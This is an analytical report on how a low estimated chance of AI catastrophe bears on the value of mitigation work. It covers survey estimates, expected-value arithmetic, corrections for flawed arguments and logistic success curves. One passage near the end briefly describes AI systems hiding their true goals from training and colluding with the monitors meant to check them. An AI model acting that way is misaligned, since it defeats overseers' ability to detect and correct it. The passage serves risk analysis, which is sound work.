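# How a low estimated chance of AI catastrophe bears on the value of mitigation work

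## What a low estimate says, and the argument drawn from it

Here, AI catastrophe means that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death or permanent disempowerment of most or all of humanity. AI researchers have published numerical estimates of the chance of this for about a decade, and newspapers have printed them almost daily since September 2026. Such an estimate is popularly called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Mitigation is any work that aims to lower the chance, including technical safety research, security at AI companies, regulation, limits on who can use the most capable systems, and slower development. All of it requires some sacrifice, and people who think the chance of catastrophe is small tend to doubt that the sacrifice is worthwhile.

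Their reasoning, set out as premises, runs like this:

1. The chance of AI catastrophe is low.
2. The value of mitigation is proportional to that chance.
3. So mitigation is unimportant.

The second premise is plausible, since halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points of danger, while halving a 2% risk removes only one. But the first premise needs attention before the second, because "the chance of AI catastrophe is low" leaves out what would have to happen, by when, and how much mitigation the speaker already expects from other people.

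### How one person's figure moves

The estimated chance of an AI disaster depends on which outcome forecasters are asked about. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and 89 experts among the participants. According to the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the superforecasters put the chance by 2100 at 2.1% for an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, and at 0.38% for AI-caused extinction. The same people gave both figures, and the first is more than five times the second. Neither outcome quite matches AI catastrophe as defined above. Both figures leave out a permanent loss of human control with few deaths, which would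 count as a catastrophe. The first also includes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover, which would not count.

The deadline attached to an estimate can change when people restate it, even if they also quote it correctly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at over 10% "within the next decade". Tim Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, quotes the post word for word. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) keeps the wording in its article, but the summary at the top has "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also quotes the post correctly but then restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030.

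On the plain reading, Hubinger's period ends in 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the danger is constant, and 10% is his minimum. Still, the slip turns a figure that many people would call low into one that almost nobody would.

The best recent material on how estimates move is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked once assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and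 physical tasks. The first two rows below give the median expert's answers. The third row is calculated for a hypothetical person who accepts both sets of answers, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a one in four chance.

| Assumption about AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
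| One chance in four of rapid | 0.3% | 2% | 4% |

This person can honestly answer "0.3%", "4%" or "10%", depending on what the questioner has in mind. The figures for extinction are lower still. If extinction is about a fifth as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly the ratio in the 2022 tournament, the 4% becomes about 0.8% and the 0.3% becomes about 0.06%. The ratio comes from different people, so the result is only an illustration. The same beliefs can therefore give figures from 0.06% to 10%.

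Speakers state the assumption about mitigation least often, and it may matter most to the inference. In written reasons collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters doubted that a disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity because they expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. The median expert on the same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So at least some forecasts are low partly because the forecaster expects mitigation, and forgoing mitigation because of such a forecast would remove one of the reasons it was low. A reader makes this objection in a comment under an article on expert estimates by the commentator Richard Hanania, calling the step from unworried forecasters to no regulation "obviously invalid".

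Suppose, for illustration, that the person with the 4% figure thinks the risk is 1% if governments impose strict controls and 7% if they do not, and considers the two equally likely. The 4% figure correctly reports that person's overall belief, but a government deciding whether to impose the controls needs the 7% figure, which is the risk without them. This report therefore defines the baseline risk, p, as the estimated chance of catastrophe before the particular work under discussion is added.

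A few people do state what their estimates assume about mitigation. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. (The same essay reports a figure of about 50%, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.) *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a chance above 10% of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Under what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. The bar for "catastrophic" was far lower than extinction, for instance more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100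 billion, so we can infer little about the risk of extinction from these percentages. But the experts did give very different answers when asked to assume that mitigation happens.

### The current estimates

The largest recent set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. One question, which set no deadline, asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss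 of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

According to Hanania, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the places where the authors found their sample. They also warn that even expert opinion may be inaccurate about an unprecedented risk.

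The median had been 5% a year earlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 question, on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gives a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered it. Grace and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that another version of the question in the same 2023 survey, about humans' inability to control advanced AI, had a median answer of 10%. That is odd, because catastrophe through loss of control is only one kind of catastrophe that AI advances could cause, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds combined. Either the wording or the difference between the groups who saw each version was enough to double the median.

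Ten per cent has become a fairly standard answer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of putting the survey's question to 241 models from 33 developers. Because language models learn from human writing, their agreement with the human median may show little more than how widely the number has spread.

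Lower figures mostly come from professional forecasters or forecasting programs. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is lower still, especially given the much longer period. The Irish Times reports that Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in her book on prediction that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group, though she also thinks the wide disagreement shows how little anybody knows. The 0.38% figure is old for this field, since the tournament that produced it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

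At the other end, Shendruk lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Her table gives no deadlines, so these estimates cannot be compared directly with the forecasts for 2030 or 2050.

"Low" will mean a baseline risk between roughly 0.01% and 5%. That range includes the superforecasters' and AI forecasters' figures, the median researcher's estimate in 2023, and all but one of the entries in the table above. It excludes the median researcher's estimate in the latest survey, and the views of people who think the chance is zero or so near zero that ordinary reasoning about probabilities may fail. Whether anyone should rely on such numbers is a separate dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody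 should, although they accept that a sound estimate of 10% over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society.

### Expected value, and what the work is worth

The inference from a probability to a judgement about importance relies on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000 and a 99% chance of winning nothing has an expected value of £10. This is the average amount it would pay over a great many draws, and the usual proposal is to treat it as what the ticket is worth.

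The same calculation applies to mitigation, with two outcomes: catastrophe, or no catastrophe. Let G stand for how good the future is expected to be if no AI catastrophe happens, and B for how good or bad it is expected to be if one does. Before the work, catastrophe has probability p, so the expected value of the future is

(1 − p)G + pB.

Now somebody does a piece of mitigation. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by r percentage points, from p to p − r. It may also change what the future is like when no catastrophe happens, from G to G + ΔG, where ΔG can be positive or negative. And it has a cost, C. The expected value becomes

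(1 − p + r)(G + ΔG) + (p − r)B − C.

Subtract the first expression from the second, and what remains is the value of the work:

**r(G − B) + (1 − p + r)ΔG − C.**

In the first term, G − B is the difference in value between a future without the catastrophe and a future with it, and r is how much the work reduces the probability of catastrophe. The second term is the change in the value of the catastrophe-free future, multiplied by the chance of getting that future once the work is done. C covers everything people give up for the work, including benefits of AI that it delays. All the values have to be in the same unit, such as lives, money or some broader measure of welfare. The formula also assumes that the work does not change B, so it would need another term for work that made a catastrophe milder without making it less likely.

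In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example in which ΔG is zero. He considers work by mathematicians that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1%, which his arithmetic treats as a tenth of a percentage point, and estimates that it would save over eight million lives in expectation. If we count only people now alive, G is about 8.2 billion lives and B is zero. With r at 0.1 percentage points, r(G − B) is 8.2 million lives. If the money for the work could otherwise have gone to health programmes that would have saved half a million people, C is 0.5 million and the work is worth a net 7.7 million lives.

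That calculation does not use the baseline risk, p, so the answer is the same whether the work lowers the risk from 5% to 4.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. But p caps the benefit, because no work can remove more risk than there is. At a baseline of 0.01%, the bottom of the low range, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is impossible, and even perfect mitigation would save 820,000 lives in expectation. A low estimate therefore limits the maximum value of mitigation, but it does not determine how close a given piece of work comes to that maximum.

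The second premise of the inference can now be stated exactly. Value is proportional to p if the work removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is, and if ΔG and C are both zero. The assumption of a fixed share needs its own argument, because forecasts of catastrophe contain no information about how hard the danger is to reduce. Proportionality also gives only the ratio between two values, not their size. Mitigation would be worth a tenth as much at 1% as at 10%, but a tenth of a very large number can still be large. In another comment under Hanania's article, a reader goes further than the formula and argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policies.

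A forecast of p constrains the other two terms, ΔG and C, even less. Mitigation can affect which companies, states or groups obtain advanced AI, and so what sort of future follows if there is no catastrophe. ΔG includes that effect, and a low p doesn't reduce it. With a baseline of 1%, the formula gives ΔG a weight of at least 99%. Two people who agree on that 1% can disagree about whether ΔG is positive or negative, and so about whether a given measure does good or harm. They can disagree just as widely about C, which is a small sum for a week of extra safety tests but could, for a ten-year delay to advanced AI, include every life the technology would have saved in that time.

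## How far a low estimate can be trusted

Someone who puts the baseline risk at 0.1% needs a reason to think it is 0.1% and not 5%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anybody has one, as they argued in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued it in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

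### The case against using the numbers

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones because they can model how an impact's energy relates to its frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but we can learn little from them about whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. We also have no tested theory from which to calculate the risk. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people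 could control the AI.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ widely. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too low to tell apart from zero on the published graph.

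A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle whose estimate of AI catastrophe is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet someone comparing their scores would need around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the difference.

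All this applies to any estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor direct it at the high ones. They suspect estimates are biased upward, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that there are also reasons for underestimation, but set them aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction.

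That is a reasonable principle about who should carry the burden of proof, but it doesn't make a low figure any more accurate. A person who is confident of 0.1% has no better reference class, theory or record than a person who is confident of 20%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

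Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In a comment under the essay, a reader asks how they can know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. Their claims about restrictions and estimates are consistent, because we can know that a policy makes something more likely without knowing how likely it was to begin with, though the essay leaves the argument about restrictions for later. The reader's other question is harder to answer, since a policy chosen only because it helps when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 10%.

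Some decisions have to be made before better estimates are available. Delaying a powerful AI system by a year could be right if the baseline risk is 10% and wrong if it is 0.01%. A government that refuses to impose the delay is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this to the decision NASA faced when engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide. The paper concludes that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

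Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, likewise defends using probabilities for unique events in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. According to a summary posted under her essay, one advantage is that we can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI progress are useful, so the dispute is about whether skill at forecasting progress carries over to forecasting catastrophe. Harford mentions that the AI forecasters he describes also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, which we can observe and from which we might learn something about larger ones.

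### When the reasoning behind a tiny figure may be wrong

Very low estimates often depend on a specific argument. Somebody might reason, for example, that AI systems will always need people to run power stations and repair machines, so no AI system could dispose of humanity and survive. If the argument is sound, the risk is tiny. But the argument may be unsound, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

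P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The overall risk, P(X), is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound. A report that argues for a low risk gives only P(X | A), but its readers tend to mistake this for P(X).

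In the paper's example, a report gives the risk of some catastrophe as one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Assuming a one in a thousand chance of flawed reasoning is not harsh on experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

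The paper's main case is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of the physics behind the number, so almost all the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the physics is wrong. Ord and colleagues concluded that the danger was greater than the official estimates, though it could still be very small.

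Now take somebody whose argument gives a 0.01% chance of AI catastrophe. Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 4% if it is. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.0095% + 0.2% ≈ 0.21%.

This is 21 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the argument had shown that catastrophe was impossible, the overall risk would still be 0.2%. Someone who accepts the 4% would need to put the chance of a mistake below one in 400 to keep the overall risk down to 0.01%. Few arguments about a technology that does not yet exist deserve that much confidence.

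When an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. This is Ord and colleagues' reply to the objection that a mistake might just as well mean that the true risk is lower. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. An argument for a 95% risk, with the same 5% chance of failure and the same 4% fallback, supports about 90%. An estimate of 3% barely changes, rising to 3.05%, because it is already close to the fallback.

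The 4% is the weak point, because a sceptic may think the risk would be only 0.1% even if the argument failed, which makes the total about 0.015%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes in their models, but they note that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues agree that these values can't be estimated accurately, but say that crude ones are enough to change how we see a tiny estimate. That seems right, since the sceptic has to defend the 0.1% as well as the original argument.

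Some low figures need no such correction. If a superforecaster's 0.38% already includes her doubts about her own reasoning, correcting for them would count them twice. A second argument for a low estimate can also make the correction smaller. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.25%, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 0.02%. But two arguments that both assume slow progress in AI are not independent, because rapid progress would make both fail.

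### Multiplying uncertain steps

A low estimate can also come from breaking the catastrophe into steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate a chance of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. The steps include people building powerful AI systems, those systems seeking power in harmful ways, and the systems permanently disempowering humanity.

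*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by the health economist Bates, examined the method. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a similar chain, assuming that human-level AI is invented. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a randomly chosen person's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65%, as readers of the forum version discussed.

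A smaller example shows how the same set of answers can give two such different numbers. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps. We think the probability of each step is either 10% or 90%, and we consider the two equally likely. Learning about one step would not change our estimates for the others.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe in this case |
|---|---|---|
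| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half the cases, because one low number makes the whole product low, however high the others are. The geometric mean, which multiplies values together and takes a root, is 2.7%. The ordinary average, which weights each risk by the chance of its case, is 12.5%. Bates's 1.6% is a variant of the geometric mean, calculated from odds.

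Calculating expected value requires the ordinary average. Nearly three quarters of the expected deaths in the example fall in the first row, and somebody who used 2.7% would leave most of them out. One of Bates's readers illustrates this with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The average chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. A geometric average of the odds gives a chance of about 10%, and anyone who relied on that would turn the bet down.

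Bates accepted the logic for coins and bets, but saw a case for the geometric mean when combining many people's forecasts. The same reader agreed about pooling forecasts, but argued that once you have settled your own beliefs, you should still act on the ordinary average. Bates cared more about the spread than about either average. If there is a good chance that the risk is very low and a small chance that it is terrifying, it is worth finding out which is true, because you would plan differently in each case.

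All of these products share two weaknesses, and Bates acknowledges both. The first is that the steps may be linked. In the three-step example, suppose all three steps depend on one unknown fact, which makes their probabilities either all 90% or all 10%. The average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, although the estimate for each step is unchanged. In Bates's survey, links between each person's answers seem to have mattered less. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different people, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and missing answers may explain part of the change. Extreme answers mattered more, since removing them raised the figure to about 7%.

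The other weakness is that a chain of steps covers only one path to catastrophe. Bates's model assumes that people build only one system capable of causing it. If they built five, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing catastrophe, the total chance would be about 8%. A chain with many steps also tends to give a low answer whatever its subject. Another reader multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, and such products average about 1.6%. Bates replied, fairly, that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that people who see many paths to catastrophe should publish a model of them.

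### Forecasts that already count on the work

Some forecasts are low because the forecaster expects mitigation, so citing them against mitigation is circular. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it and might well succeed. Allowing for that attempt lowers the estimated chance of extinction, but it does not make preparation unnecessary. The commenter adds that AI is a harder case because it is unclear what a world without mitigation would look like, since companies try to make AI systems reliable and controllable anyway to sell a good product. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. This goes too far, because the baseline risk leaves out only the particular mitigation work under discussion.

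Interviews from 2019 contain estimates of the right kind. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, spoke to Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, who were all fairly optimistic that AI would turn out safe without special effort. Shah, who summarised the conversations in his Alignment Newsletter, thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe "without additional intervention by longtermists", meaning people who give great weight to the distant future. Christiano thought that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce that loss to 5%.

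Neither figure depends on the extra work being done, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano is optimistic but still thinks AI safety is worth working on because the risk is large, few people work on it and progress is possible. Hanson, by contrast, thought that perhaps a hundred people should pay attention and that most effort would be wasted until the problem became clearer. His case for waiting was about how much early work could achieve, which is a separate question from how likely catastrophe is.

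Still, these are baselines for one group's extra effort, not for mitigation as a whole. Shah was optimistic largely because he expected AI researchers to notice problems in advance and fix them. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Christiano thought people who were not yet worried might become so as human-level AI approached. If an AI company closed its safety team because of Shah's 90%, it would remove some of the work that the estimate assumes.

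Shah's figure also depended heavily on AI improving gradually. If progress came in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less sure of that number than of his others. His two figures imply that he gave a sudden jump no more than about a one in seven chance. Anyone who thinks a jump is more likely than that, and accepts the 70%, should expect a higher risk than he did.

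### How exact the number needs to be

Some people think the exact estimate matters little once the risk is above a certain level. *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats seem less likely than that to end civilisation for good. On this view, the list of useful projects would be much the same at 1% as at 99%. Bates similarly argues that many cheap measures would be worth the money at 1%, so people can fund those before working out whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

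A reader who works on setting priorities replied that reliable figures would be more valuable than billions of dollars of funding. Companies and governments need them to decide how much to spend, how long to delay a release for safety tests, and whether to race a rival to advanced AI when racing raises the risk of accidents.

Whether the estimate matters depends on how much money or time the measure takes. Suppose the measure removes a tenth of the baseline risk, and we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive. We can measure the money or time by the number of lives it could have saved in other ways.

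| Baseline risk | Lives saved in expectation | Worth 10,000 lives? | Worth 1 million? | Worth 20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 8.2 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 82,000 | Yes | No | No |

The measure with the smallest downside, perhaps a research programme, is worth taking at every risk level considered. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% changes the decision only for measures with very large downsides, such as a long delay to technology that would save many lives. Bates suggests that if the risk is high, we might give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to reduce it. If the risk is low, Bates suggests we might treat it as we treat natural pandemics, with little preparation and a huge response when one breaks out.

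The decision for the middle column, which could represent a large government programme, changes between 0.01% and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if policymakers believed in even a 1% risk to billions of lives, the implication would be far more spending on mitigation and perhaps a halt to AI development, and they think the evidence is much too weak to support that. But weak evidence is also a poor reason to settle on 0.01%. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a mistake raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. Removing a tenth of a 0.21% risk would save about 1.7 million lives in expectation, so a measure whose burden is as bad as losing a million lives would be worth taking.

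## The size of the risk and the amount that work removes

The measure in the last example removed a tenth of the baseline risk, whether that risk was 10% or 0.01%. But work on a small risk might remove a larger or smaller share of it than work on a big one. So we need both the baseline risk, p, and the share of it that the work removes, s. Multiplying them gives the risk reduction in percentage points, r, which we use in the formula for the value of the work.

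### Points and shares

Suppose one programme cuts the risk from 99% to 90% and another cuts it from 10% to 1%. If we count the 8.2 billion people now alive, the two compare like this:

| | From 99% to 90% | From 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 9 | 9 |
| Share of the risk removed | 9% | 90% |
| Chance of survival multiplied by | 10 | 1.1 |
| Lives saved in expectation | 738 million | 738 million |

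The two programmes have equal expected value, though either can sound like the greater achievement because the first makes survival ten times as likely and the second removes nine tenths of the danger.

The sceptic is still right that r, the amount of risk the work removes, cannot exceed the baseline risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects a programme to eliminate it should value the programme no more than someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the programme to remove a hundredth of it, because both expect a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

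People who argue for mitigation sometimes treat this maximum as the value of the work. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, puts the chance of AI doom within 15 years at 2.76%. The writer notes that the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, expects that to grow at least tenfold over the next century, and so values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion or more. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $1 trillion. The writer concludes that even somebody who puts the risk at one in a thousand should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it.

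The conclusion follows only if spending the trillion dollars removes the whole risk. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the benefit is $100 billion, and if it removes a hundredth, the benefit is $10 billion, both far less than the amount spent. A smaller budget might still be well worth spending, since $1 billion that removed a hundredth of the same risk would return ten times its cost.

Another writer on the forum, who prefers to donate to a malaria charity, did estimate the share of the risk that work would remove. This writer started with a 6% risk and supposed that some measures could remove a tenth of it, with a 10% chance that people find those measures and a 10% chance that they then carry them out. The expected share is one part in a thousand, which saves an expected 480,000 of 8 billion lives. The charity saves a life for about $4,000, so the work is worth up to $1.92 billion. That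 is about 500 times less than the first writer's trillion, even though the baseline risk is 60 times higher, because the second writer expected the work to remove much less of the risk and put a much lower dollar value on each life.

A reader found it odd that the writer thought things would most likely go well, yet was almost certain that nobody could help if they didn't.

### Whether a low risk makes work less useful

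Work on a small risk might be easy, because the problem is nearly solved, or useless, because it will be solved whatever we do. A simple model helps to assess these possibilities. Suppose we avoid catastrophe if the quality of all safety work exceeds the difficulty of the problem, which is uncertain. A little extra work raises the quality slightly, so it changes the outcome only if the difficulty lies between the old quality and the new. This is unlikely if we think we are probably far above or far below the required standard, and most likely when we think success and failure are equally probable.

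The algebra is short if our uncertainty follows a particular bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Let x be the amount of effort and d our best guess at the difficulty, in the same units. The risk is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(x − d)).

If we plot this risk against effort, we get an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), equal exp(d − x), so each unit of effort divides the odds by the same number, about 2.7. The slope of the curve is

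dp/dx = −p(1 − p).

So a small amount of effort lowers the risk by that amount times p(1 − p). The table gives p(1 − p) for four baseline risks, and the effect of a larger piece of work that halves the odds.

| Baseline risk | p(1 − p) | Risk after halving the odds | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 96.1% | 1.9 |

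At the low end, this supports the sceptic's second premise. When p is small, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the same work removes about the same share of the risk, and its value is roughly proportional to the baseline. But the model doesn't imply that the work is useless. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should expect a small effort to reduce it by about a thirteenth as much as someone who puts it at 50% should, and by about as much as someone who puts it at 98% should. So if a small effort isn't justified at 2%, it isn't justified at 98% either, in this model. The two nine-point cuts in the first table also require equal effort, since each divides the odds of catastrophe by 11.

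Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to hopeless projects in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An investor in a drone company asks a security expert to raise the chance that the drones will be secure from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that progress multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to 0.0%. A project that started with a 15% chance would be worth trying to improve. Multiplying its odds by five would raise the chance to about 47%.

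*Success without dignity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the pessimists in the same terms, placing humanity somewhere above the bottom of the curve, where each improvement helps.

The formula can mislead when p is an average over very different possibilities. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk at 2%. Anna thinks the problem is fairly easy and is uncertain only in the way the model describes. Ben thinks there is a 96% chance that the problem solves itself and a 4% chance that it is hard, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 50%. On Anna's view, the first work done removes risk at a rate of 0.02. On Ben's, the rate is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, because the work usually makes no difference. But Ben's rate falls more slowly, so after enough work to cut the odds tenfold, Anna's is about 0.002 and Ben's is about 0.003. Ben should also ignore work that helps only if the problem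 is easy, since all of his risk comes from the case where it is hard.

The model also assumes that every unit of effort divides the odds by the same number, which is doubtful when safety techniques fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem. An AI system that learned early in training to hide its real goals could defeat several techniques at once, and AI systems might collude with the systems meant to monitor them. In such cases, developers could not rely on one technique to work when another fails, as they hope to do by using several.

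Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, so adding the second safeguard removes nine tenths of the risk left by the first. If there is instead a 5% chance of a shared cause that defeats both, and the remaining failures are independent, both fail about 5.3% of the time, so adding the second removes only about half of that risk.

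Work also removes no risk if nobody uses it. The same paper gives the example of a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but they would be so much less useful than modern ones that many developers would ignore the proposal.

### Diminishing returns

The S-curve measures effort in units that divide the odds by a fixed number, and leaves open how many people or dollars a unit takes. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to think about this when we can't guess a problem's difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 100 to 1 million person-years, and the answer is equally likely to lie in each tenfold step of that range. The chance of solving it by the time people have put in z person-years is

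log(z/100) / log(1,000,000/100).

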